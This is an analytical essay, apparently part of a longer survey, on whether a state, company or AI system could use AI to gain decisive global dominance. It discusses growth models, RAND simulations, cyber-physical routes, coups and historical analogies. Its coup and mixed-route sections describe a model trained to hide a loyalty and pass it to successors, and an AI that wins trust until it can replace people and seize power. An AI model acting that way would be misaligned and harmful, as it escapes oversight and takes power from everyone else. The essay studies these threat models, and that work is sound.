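Davidson thinks it unlikely that one company could outgrow the world, though he finds the idea surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else, then protecting its lead by buying up most AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. Once AI did nearly all the world's mental work, the company would control nearly all of it. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a competitor caught up.

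The company couldn't buy that much capital. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual output. To reach that total from $1 trillion in the nine months left, the company's factories and robots would have to double every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson himself estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months, and reaching $400 trillion would take more than eight years.

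He later raised his estimate of the company's chances. He had used a doubling time for the moment AGI arrives, but the company could start its build-up with the far better AI available at the end of a software intelligence explosion. He still said he would bet against the company. Governments would also have strong security reasons to step in, because industry on that scale can produce weapons. But it is easier for a company than for a country to refuse sales that would help others copy its technology.

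### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

Davidson's curve shows what happens if growth accelerates in one particular way. RAND's model of decisive economic advantage, by the economist Tobias Sytsma, covers many combinations of assumptions, including some in which the follower catches up. It divides the world into a leader and a follower and treats AGI as a perfect substitute for human labour. It then tracks four gaps between them:

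- **T, technology:** how capable each side's AI is.
- **D, deployment:** how widely each side uses AI in its economy.
- **H, hardware:** how much capacity each side has to run AI.
- **K, capital:** how many machines, buildings and other productive assets each side has.

The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so 0 means parity, about 0.7 means that the leader has twice as much, and about 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. The income gap, G, combines three of them:

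G = αK + (1 − α)(T + D)

RAND sets α, capital's share of income, at 0.3. The leader begins with a temporary head start. Once that has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

- change in T = λ₁T + βD
- change in D = ρT + λ₂D − τ(D − H)
- change in H = μG + λ₃H

The three λ terms describe how each gap would change by itself. If λ₁ is negative, the technology gap shrinks as the follower copies the leader. At −0.14, for example, it halves in about five years. If λ₁ is positive, the gap widens by itself, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.

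The other terms connect the gaps to each other. The leader learns from using its AI (β), and better AI is easier to put to use (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ). The term with τ applies only when D is larger than H, because nobody can run more AI than their hardware allows. In that case the leader learns only from the AI it can run, so H replaces D in the first equation and in the income gap.

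Investment either adjusts at once to differences in productivity (the fast rule) or moves K a little towards G each year (the slow rule). When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but can't make the gap shrink instead.

A lead can grow without an intelligence explosion. Suppose hardware is plentiful, and both λ₁ and λ₂ are negative, so that each gap would close by itself. The lead still grows if

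βρ > λ₁λ₂

RAND calls this the *development flywheel*. The left side measures how strongly technology and deployment reinforce each other, and the right side measures how quickly the two gaps fade. In one of RAND's illustrations, both λ terms are −0.2 and both β and ρ are 0.9. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows even though the follower copies quickly. In another, meant to represent stalled AI progress, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λ terms are −0.25. The left side is then 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

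If hardware is scarce, a leader can use its higher income to buy more, learn from the additional AI it can run, and earn still more. With fast investment, the lead grows if βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ). If λ₁ and λ₃ are both −0.2 and β is 0.5, the lead fades when μ is 0.05 and grows when μ is 0.06. RAND scales μ to match the share of national output that goes into additional AI infrastructure, so in this example raising investment from roughly 5% to 6% of output turns a fading lead into a growing one. A shortage of chips or electricity may therefore help the leader, if it can pay to relieve the shortage faster than the follower can.

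### What the simulations found

RAND ran the model 4,000 times with different parameters. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was either fast or slow. The two sides converged in 20.0 to 23.6% of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. In 39 to 62%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the two sides technically diverged, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

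A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed the share of runs that converged. Hundredfold gaps were least common with a 3-month head start and slow investment, and most common with a 24-month head start and fast investment.

Among the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included self-reinforcing AI progress. These took about ten years on average, and the fastest took about three. RAND put a run in this group whenever λ₁ was positive, even if other feedback also helped the leader. Only 82 runs reached a hundredfold gap without self-reinforcing AI progress, 80 of them through reinvestment in hardware and two through the development flywheel. Their median time was about 14.5 years, according to RAND's summary.

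If the two sides start level, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open a hundredfold gap in 20 years. In an earlier paper, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, the same economist estimated that economies where AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce would have a similar growth advantage, 25 percentage points or more by 2045, over economies that use AI only as a tool (Sytsma, 2025). A hundredfold gap is therefore consistent with his other modelling, but that estimate isn't independent evidence that such growth is possible.

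These shares depend on the ranges RAND assumed, so none of them is a probability. RAND drew each parameter at random from its range, treating every value as equally likely. The range for λ₁ ran from −0.30 to 0.50, and AI progress reinforces itself when λ₁ is above zero. That choice of range was enough to make AI progress reinforce itself in 62.5% of draws. If RAND had stopped the range at 0.10, the figure would have been 25%.

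The upper limit depends on several estimates. RAND takes the finding that AI software progress is equivalent to doubling the available computing power every six months, and assumes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast. It also assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives copying. Together these give about 0.53, which RAND rounds down to 0.5. Studies of past AI progress give some support for the share that matters for the gap, but nobody has measured the share that survives copying, which is what Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about.

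The results differ greatly depending on the sign of λ₁. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive value, and 1,942 of those (nearly 80%) reached a hundredfold gap. About 1,500 would have had a negative value, and only 82 of those (about 5%) reached it. The model's stability conditions rule out convergence when λ₁ is positive, so every run that converged had a negative value, and these made up more than half of the negative group. The simulations are therefore much more useful to someone who already has a view on self-reinforcing AI progress than to someone trying to form one.

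The model's simplicity also favours runaway leads. The strength of copying stays the same whatever the gap, although a follower has more to gain from copying when it is far behind. RAND notes that if catch-up grew stronger with the gap, some runaway leads would level off at a very large but finite size. The model also leaves out trade in goods, alliances and third parties, so it can't be used to test Davidson's point that everyone outside the leading bloc might combine.

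### Intervening late

RAND also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income reached five times its own. One response, *full-stack denial*, slows the leader's AI progress and restricts its hardware expansion. The other, *ecosystem containment*, keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access. The table shows how many of the hundredfold gaps each response averted by year 20.

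| Response | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against a lead that depends on investment, because it cuts several links in the loop between income, hardware and learning. It is much less effective against self-reinforcing AI progress. In the runs that still reached a hundredfold gap, even strong denial delayed it by only 1.3 years on average. Acting earlier helped, and in the explosive runs strong denial averted about 25% of hundredfold gaps if the follower used it soon enough.

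The 92.8% comes from only about 80 runs and depends on the follower being able to carry out the policy. A country with a fifth of the leader's income may have no way to restrict the leader's chips or slow its research. It would need to control something the leader could not quickly replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines.

### From output to control

RAND doesn't claim that a decisive economic advantage would let the leader coerce anyone. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either country because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that his essay had overlooked this. He replied that such a large economic lead would also bring a technological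 lead, which might eventually let the leader remove a rival's ability to retaliate. Growth would then fund the means of domination, but the leader would still have to build and use them.

RAND derives its gap from output per person, but a country's share of world output also depends on its population. If a country with 4% of the world's people had 100 times the income per head of everyone else, it would produce about 80% of world output. A country with 0.1% of the world's people and the same advantage would produce only about 9%, far short of the half that Davidson's argument requires.

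The location of the factories also matters. If American companies own robots in Germany, their output counts as German, and the German government can tax it. It could also seize the robots, unless the United States was able and willing to stop it. A bloc that outgrew everyone else would be a singleton only if its members accepted a single authority.

Rivals would have years to intervene militarily, a possibility Davidson deliberately sets aside. Even the explosive runs in RAND's model took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap. A major power that saw its share of world output shrinking towards nothing would keep its armed forces for much of that time and could attack the leader's data centres, power stations and factories while it still had a chance of succeeding. To defend them, the leader would need weapons and cyber defences long before its economy had outgrown the rest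 of the world.

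## The view that the route would combine digital and physical means

On a third view, an actor would use digital and physical means together, because each makes up for what the other lacks. A country trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have to defend its factories for years before its size protected them. A project with only a software lead could act much sooner, but it could not occupy a port or guard a power station.

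Digital means are fast and easy to hide or copy, but victims can often undo their effects. In *The Myth of Cyberwar*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that cyberwar alone can't conquer anyone and can rarely coerce them. He expects internet attacks to support ordinary military force far more often than they replace it. In an article for Lawfare, he writes that a rocket strike on an oil refinery does lasting damage, while the victim of a cyber attack can usually restore its systems fairly quickly and at moderate cost.

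Russia's experience in Ukraine fits this argument. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Russia spent nearly a decade trying to wear Ukraine down with disruptive cyber attacks and information operations. In February 2022, it tried to take by force what those methods had failed to get.

Physical means can make control last. Soldiers can hold territory for as long as someone supplies them, and whoever owns the chip factories decides who gets chips. But armies and factories take years to build, cost a lot and are hard to hide from satellites.

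Good Authority, a site run by political scientists, gives an example of digital and physical means working together. An air force bombing a defended target benefits from a cyber attack on the defender's radar and communications. The defender may have its radar working again by evening, but a software patch can't repair the damage done by the bombs.

### Four ways to combine them

Digital work can speed up the design and running of physical industry, which helps an actor turn its lead into power over others. Some of the gain requires no construction, because better software improves existing machines. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives the examples of piloting software for military drones and targeting software for missile defence. A better piloting program adds military power only for an actor that has drones to run it on, and an army with 10,000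 drones would benefit as soon as it installed the program.

An actor can also use espionage and disruption to delay its rivals while its own industry grows. This helps it finish before they respond, and partly answers Gartzke's point that the effects of cyber attacks are temporary. Suppose two countries have equal industries that both double every year. If sabotage stops one country's growth for a year, the other becomes twice as large and stays twice as large even after the victim repairs the damage and resumes growing. A two-month stoppage would leave a lasting gap of only about 12%. The rival can also sabotage the leader, which has more to lose if it has more factories.

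Physical control of chips, electricity and sites helps an actor gain a sufficient AI lead and keep it long enough to use it. A thief can copy a model in hours but still needs a data centre to run it, and with a tenth of the leader's chips, the thief can run roughly a tenth as many copies. The leader also needs to guard its sites. Pimpale notes that frontier AI development is currently quite vulnerable to both cyber and physical attack, so a leader without good defences keeps its lead only while its rivals tolerate it.

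Finally, an actor can persuade, pay or command existing armies, firms and governments to work for it. This also turns a lead into power over others, and can do so much sooner than an industrial build-up because the army already exists. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post compared this with the Italian mafia, which owned legitimate businesses, controlled part of the police and broke up cooperation among the rest. An AI could similarly combine production and theft with efforts to stop its opponents from coordinating.

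None of these combinations removes a rival's nuclear weapons. An actor that captured a nuclear-armed government would gain an arsenal to deter attacks, but every other nuclear power could still retaliate.

### Pimpale's pathways

Pimpale lists eight pathways to a decisive strategic advantage:

1. A disarming strike on rivals' nuclear forces
2. Swarms of autonomous drones
3. Chemical and biological weapons
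4. Industrial capture
5. Social engineering, or manipulating people
6. Cyberweapons
7. Nanotechnology
8. "Unknown unknowns"

He includes only pathways that might be enough by themselves, but he expects a real attack to combine some of them. Several already combine digital and physical means. A drone swarm, for instance, requires factories as well as software that can coordinate thousands of aircraft. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* has a similar list, drawn partly from RAND and Aschenbrenner. It adds defences against weapons of mass destruction, the automation of key industries, and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy.

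Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which can coerce people who know about them, from covert ones, which work only in secret. This distinction is more useful than the list. Gartzke explains in Lawfare why armies are mostly public capabilities and cyber attacks mostly covert ones. An enemy who learns that you have war elephants still has to fight them, but cyber attacks depend unusually heavily on surprise.

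Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies subversion, writes in another Lawfare article that once a victim discovers an operation, the remedies can be as simple as cancelling the stolen passwords, fixing the flaw and removing the malicious software. Cyber threats are therefore hard to make credible. The victim may suspect a bluff unless the attacker proves that it can get in, but that proof helps the victim shut it out.

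A mixed route could use digital and physical capabilities in sequence. The actor would first infiltrate its rivals while it built data centres and robot factories with an ordinary commercial purpose. Once its physical forces were strong enough, it could reveal them and make open threats. The dangerous period would come in between, when the build-up was large enough to alarm rivals but too small to deter them.

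Pimpale also argues that an actor willing to use a decisive advantage would take the first workable one. If the actor were nearly certain of success, waiting would give competitors time to catch up, and a later opportunity might not be as good. He then assumes that early superintelligence would reach technologies people already know about before unfamiliar ones. Together, these claims suggest that the first route to dominance would use something people can already imagine, probably a technology they would otherwise expect within 20 to 50 years. As a precedent, he cites H. G. Wells, who described atomic weapons in a 1914 novel, about thirty years before anyone built one.

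Wells's prediction is a single success picked with hindsight, and many other imagined weapons were never built. The argument about waiting is stronger, and it favours a mixed route. An actor in a hurry would have little reason to wait for a purely digital victory if it could win sooner by using an army or a factory it already controlled. But the argument applies only when the actor is nearly certain of winning, and an actor would rarely know enough about its rivals' secret defences to be that confident.

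### Modest AI with a rare physical asset

If the physical part of a plan is powerful enough, the AI might not need to be superintelligent. For example, a program might be no cleverer than today's chess software but extremely good at nuclear strategy, including the choice of targets. Many companies might be able to write such a program, but only a country with a large nuclear arsenal, such as the United States, Russia or China, could do much with it.

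Suppose the program improved a country's play by 1,000 points on Elo, the chess rating scale. A chess player with that advantage would be expected to score about 99.7% of the available points. The first nuclear power to adopt the program might have a decisive advantage until another nuclear power wrote its own. Other rare assets could play the same role, such as a national surveillance system, a drone industry or a large stock of unused computing power.

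The example helps show who would benefit, because in it the arsenal is scarce and the software is common. It's a poor guide to nuclear war, because chess players can practise against real opponents and winning doesn't harm them. A country could win a nuclear exchange by some measure and still suffer damage that no sane government would accept. Its leaders might attack anyway if they trusted the program too much, so mistaken confidence in modest AI could start a war without giving anyone dominance.

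### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The best-known historical argument for the mixed route draws on the European conquests of the early 16th century. Kokotajlo uses them to challenge the idea that an actor must start with overwhelming resources or technology.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. His target, the Aztec empire, had several million people. He gathered allies who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, took the emperor hostage and ruled the city through him. After an uprising, the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses, but Cortés then allied with the nearby city of Tlaxcala and started a wider revolt. By the final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors.

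Francisco Pizarro used a similar method against the larger Inca empire in 1532. With 168 soldiers, he ambushed the emperor at a supposedly peaceful meeting and gave orders through him for months. The Spaniards later ruled through puppet emperors.

Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He had done so by 1513, although some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

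Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors with all of Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests. They knew when they could break a promise and how to win allies, while the locals had never dealt with anything similar. In his scenario, an AI advises one side in a war between human factions. The AI might need no new physical technology, just better software for the weapons its side already has.

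Two readers, Lucy.ea8 and Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in Mexico during the war, and critics argue that it wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command and left many surviving soldiers too weak to fight. The Inca empire was already suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption" in response, then withdrew that limit after reading three long history books. He said in his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion hadn't changed, though he stresses that he isn't a historian.

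Afonso's campaign is the argument's best answer to the objection about disease, since neither plague nor civil war helped the Portuguese. But Afonso had more support from home than the other two, and he took ports without conquering the empires behind them.

Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that took the Aztec capital, so the victory was largely a rebellion by local peoples, whom the Spaniards later betrayed. That fits the view that an actor can use other people's physical power, but not the comparison in *Superintelligence Strategy*, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, between a country with sole possession of superintelligence and conquistadors who overwhelmed the Aztecs. On Kokotajlo's account, the invaders' technology was nowhere near overwhelming, and they won only by getting other people to fight with them.

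The conquests also took longer than their early episodes suggest. Spain did not fully dominate the Inca empire until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. A modern actor would need to win over or defeat every major power, and those powers can also study what Cortés did.

### AI-enabled coups

Pizarro gained the Inca Empire's obedience by capturing the emperor who gave its orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes a modern version, in which a small group uses AI to seize a state from within. The state already has the physical means, such as its army, police and power stations, so the plotters only need to make sure that the AI running them is loyal to the group.

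Today even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of them refuse, the regime falls. AI that could do those jobs would remove this check, because a head of state could openly use it to replace anyone who might refuse.

Someone at an AI company might do the same secretly. They could train a model that appears to obey the law but serves one person at a critical moment, then wait for the government to put it into military systems. If AI systems were also building their successors, they might pass on the hidden loyalty. A group with exclusive access to the best AI might need neither method, because it could use the AI's skill at hacking, persuasion and planning to take over by more familiar means.

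A coup of this kind would work only where a state had already handed much of its power to AI. In an army that still consisted mainly of people, soldiers could disobey. The plotters would also have to trust the AI they used, since the plan depends on keeping other people out and they couldn't easily get anyone else to supervise it. A system with aims of its own could then take power for itself.

A successful coup would still be a long way from a singleton. A group that took over the United States would control about a quarter of world output and a large nuclear arsenal, but China and Russia would have the same reasons to resist as before. The group would still have to meet the same five requirements as any other state.

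### What each actor would have to add

The mixed route looks different depending on what an actor already has.

| Actor | Starts with | Would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| State | Territory, armed forces, legal power over companies and sometimes nuclear weapons | Control of the best AI, and a way to get slow institutions to use it |
| Company | AI models, computing power and skilled staff | Armed protection, and energy and factories that no government can seize |
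| AI system | Skills that it can copy to any suitable computer | Secure computers, and people or robots to act for it |

A state needs to add the least to combine digital and physical means. It already has an army, which no company can order it to hand over, and if its companies have the best AI, it can order them to cooperate. Gartzke thinks conflict conducted over the internet strengthens powers that are already dominant and seldom threatens them. If AI works the same way, the combined route favours the United States and China over any newcomer.

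A company could buy factories, but a government could confiscate them. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, Christiano argued that governments would be much more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it steal the world's resources without serious consequences. A company would therefore need a government that protected it, was too dependent on it to object, or was secretly under its control.

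An AI system acting for itself would need all of this and a safe place to run. It might most easily get the physical means by making itself useful to a state or a company, as the adviser in Kokotajlo's scenario does. It would then depend on people continuing to trust it, at least until it could replace them.

### More parts to go wrong

Critics can reply that every extra component gives a plan another way to fail. If a plan needs all five of its parts to work, and each has an independent 80% chance of working, it succeeds only about 33% of the time. Extra components also make secrecy harder. A covert operation with a 5% chance of discovery each month has about a 54% chance of staying secret for a year. Four such operations have only about a 9% chance of all staying secret that long, and one discovery might be enough to alert everyone.

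The digital and physical parts also have to work together. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, finds that cyber operations face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, so improving one tends to worsen the others. A cyberattack timed to help an air raid needs all three, because it must take effect at the right hour and do enough damage without spreading to systems the attacker also relies on.

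Luisa Rodriguez, summarising an interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writes that nobody can test a disarming strike or a malware campaign on the real target, so it is very hard to be confident that either would work. A plan that combined the two might need both to work on the first attempt and on the same day.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that an actor with both digital and physical means won't necessarily combine them well. Before the invasion, some commentators expected large cyber attacks alongside the fighting, and others expected them instead of it. Kostyuk and Gartzke (2022), in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia’s Invasion*, found that the attacks were much more modest than either group had predicted. They argue that cyber and conventional conflict aren't directly causally related. This is good evidence against assuming that digital and physical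 force naturally go together, but weaker evidence about advanced AI, which might coordinate them far better than Russia's human planners did.

The arithmetic also changes if the parts can replace one another. If any one of the five were enough by itself, the plan would fail only when all five failed, about once in 3,000 attempts. A real plan would lie between needing all five parts and needing only one. For example, when Cortés lost control of the Aztec capital, he found new allies and came back with a larger army.

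Discovery doesn't always stop a takeover either. The Aztec emperor knew Cortés was coming and received him warily, but he misjudged what a few hundred foreigners were willing to do once they were inside the palace.

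## The view that no single actor would succeed

People who expect power to stay divided think that rivals would copy an AI leader's advances, or that its lead would be too small to be decisive or take too long to turn into military strength. They also expect threatened states to join forces, and they doubt that a leader would accept the losses that conquest would bring. The Aztecs couldn't copy Spanish ships and guns in the two years before their capital fell, and many of their neighbours joined the invaders. A modern AI leader's rivals would be better placed, since they already build similar systems and would have good reason to help one another.

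### How long the leads are now

Followers can copy a leader's AI by training their own models on its outputs (*distillation*), or they can use *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Wu adds that if a small team could build a self-improving AI, many teams might do so in secret, and a leader can't disable projects it doesn't know about.

Researchers usually measure a lag by looking backwards. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes a model's score on a capability index and finds the first closed model that scored at least as well. The lag is the time between the two releases. For example, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model had reached 60 by then, and the lag doesn't measure how long GLM's developer would need to reach that score.

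Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, publishes several such estimates in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking skills for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Inc. Russia reported that the American standards institute NIST assessed a leading Chinese model in April 2026.

| Comparison | Lag in months | Source |
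|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed models, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 behind closed models, cyber skills | 4–7 | AISI |
| Chinese behind American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
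| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the best American models, April 2026 | About 8 | NIST, via Inc. Russia |

More recent reports disagree about whether China is catching up. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3% behind its American rivals on the LiveBench test, down from about 9% in May, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months because of tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and stronger defences against distillation, but it didn't identify who had made the estimate.

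Both reports could be right. A gap of a few per cent can take many months to close if the last few points are the hardest to gain, and the measured gap depends heavily on the test. On the index that Tom's Hardware used, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47.

The published estimates of the lag may also be too short. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's estimate of four months, the true lag would be nearly eight. The private tests could overstate the gap, though, because testers sometimes run open models through outside providers that may degrade their performance.

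Leads among the American laboratories are harder to express in months. In Tom's Hardware's November ranking, Anthropic had the best public model, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models ranked between it and the best Chinese model. Such rankings cover only models outsiders can test. A laboratory that wanted to dominate the world would have an obvious reason to keep its best model to itself, so the measured lags are least informative about such a laboratory.

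Today's lags are not unusual for an important technology. Bostrom's table of earlier strategic races in *Superintelligence* covers bombs, missiles and spacecraft. For five of those technologies, the two superpowers were this far apart:

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955, depending on which design counts | 9 months or 3 years |
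| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | 5 years |

In each case the leader let the follower continue. The dates therefore show only how quickly a determined rival can catch up when nobody stops it by force. A sceptic about dominance also needs evidence that a rival could catch up even if the leader used force to stop it.

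### Capability in small steps

A single step up in AI capability may not give an actor a decisive advantage. If capability rises through numbered levels, AI at level 30 might give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival at level 15, but not over one at level 29. Being first to any particular level would then achieve little, and the leader would have to get many levels ahead and stay there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that people who want to race seem instead to imagine a level at which AI can defeat anything weaker, including AI from the level just below.

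Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to think this would be hard. If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up to it. Followers can also steal models, and a state that kept stealing the latest one would never be far behind. On a five-level security scale whose top level can withstand a high-priority operation by a well-resourced state, AI companies generally reach level two or three, and quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to level four.

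An intelligence explosion could take the leader from level 15 to level 30 before anyone stole anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such fast progress would make people more likely to lose control of their AI, and a government that lost control would have no strategic advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to seek dominance this way, but it does not show that power would stay divided, since the escaped AI might gain dominance itself. They do not call any of their arguments conclusive.

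### When a short lead might be enough

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a slower takeoff could still be decisive, based on a comparison with the Industrial Revolution. He thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. His example was 1939 Germany transported back to 1910. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years. Leads of that length are common, so he put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over at 30% or more, even without a sudden takeoff.

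By the same arithmetic, America's average lead of seven months over China would be decisive if progress were about 50 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

Readers disputed the history. One replied that the time-travelling German tanks would run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 couldn't supply them. Another noted that a country 30 years ahead of the world is very different from a country with one company 30 years ahead.

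Kokotajlo himself found a more serious problem. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that nobody else has and its closest follower discovers 50 a year, so the leader is two years ahead. If everyone starts working ten times as fast, the follower discovers 500 a year, and the same 100 ideas put the leader only about ten weeks ahead.

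He compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway. If each relies on its own engine, a car that entered three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. If a strong wind, which represents public knowledge, provides most of the push for both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks.

This correction removes most of the argument's force. Faster progress shortens both the lead an actor needs and the lead it has by about the same factor. The leader gains from the speed-up only if it makes a large share of the progress itself and keeps the results private. Kokotajlo thinks 30% of the strategically important research would probably be a large enough share for a corporation at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The measured lags would be a poor guide in such a case, because they come from a period when much of the field still published its methods.

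### Leaks and coalitions

The discussion that followed the 2019 argument was mainly about whether one project could keep that much to itself. Kokotajlo thought an AI company would be better at secrecy than industrial England, because it would have to guard one organisation for a few years rather than a whole economy for decades. England tried to stop its new machines from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints past the customs officers. He added that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, and still took four more years to make its own bomb.

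Christiano replied that a company that keeps its technology secret gives up income it could spend on developing more, so it falls behind companies that sell theirs. Kokotajlo answered that investors and rich parent companies can fund a project for years, as Google's parent did with the AI laboratory DeepMind. Wei Dai, another participant, suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it worked. Many AI companies now do this, though distillation lets customers recover some of what the company meant to keep.

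They also disagreed about coalitions. Kokotajlo expected a large alliance against the leader to leak badly, because some members would sell or give away its secrets. The leader could then use the alliance's research as well as its own. He also observed that the second to tenth most powerful states could always combine to defeat the first, yet they seldom do. Christiano thought nobody would need to organise an alliance, since companies that trade technology with one another already pool their progress through the world economy.

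Kokotajlo himself forecast two or three coalitions of almost equal strength, so he largely agreed with the sceptics that the world would stay divided. Christiano conceded that a major power might pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated. He doubted that companies and other small actors could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight the American government if it could take it over through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods.

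The Second World War shows both the strength and the weakness of balancing. Germany and Japan threatened so many states that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union fought on the same side despite their mutual distrust, and together they easily outproduced their enemies. But the alliance formed only after Germany had conquered most of Europe. If states waited as long to combine against an AI leader, the leader might already be too strong.

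### How armies absorb new technology

A leader that kept its secrets would still need armed forces that could use them. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than like any particular weapon, as Horowitz (2018) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. Economists call such inventions *general-purpose technologies*. These technologies keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and deliver their full benefits only after people have changed many other things to suit them.

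Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, use the history of electricity to work out how such a technology changes warfare. Armies and navies slowly gained searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of their guns, rather than the electric death rays that writers in the 1890s expected. The United States Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. The army also struggled to keep its electricians. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

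Which countries benefited from electricity depended on industry in the wider economy. Russia's armed forces sponsored electrical research and trained specialists, but the country had no leading electrical companies and depended on foreign parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Russian army was so short of signalling equipment and encryption skills that the Germans could learn its marching orders, and Russia lost 100,000 men as prisoners. Russian submarines of the same period came much closer to British standards. Ding and Dafoe use this comparison to argue that general backwardness doesn't explain Russia's failure with electricity, which required a whole industry rather than the small group of experts that submarines required.

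Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows the timetable of electricity, its full military effects could take until around the 2050s. That would give rivals decades to respond. They acknowledge that they have studied only one case and that AI differs from electricity in important ways, such as its ability to act autonomously. An AI good enough to retrain staff, redesign equipment and rewrite software could do much of the slow adaptation that people had to do for electricity. The forecast is therefore more credible for AI that remains a tool than for the kind of AI that believers in a fast takeoff expect.

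Ding and Dafoe's argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument from diffusion. Horowitz suggested that if military AI stayed close to commercial AI, it might spread quickly and narrow the gap between the United States, China and other countries. Ding and Dafoe argue that a country can acquire a technology long before its army can use it well, so a leader with a strong AI industry might extend its advantage. Slow adoption gives rivals time but does not make them the leader's equals. Because the United States and China both have large AI industries, it might strengthen both against everyone else and still leave neither dominant.

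### The American atomic monopoly

Only the United States had atomic bombs between its first test in July 1945 and the Soviet Union's in August 1949. This period is the closest historical test of whether a leader would use a weapon that seemed decisive. Von Neumann and other prominent people openly discussed attacking first, but the American government never tried to conquer or rule the world. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms.

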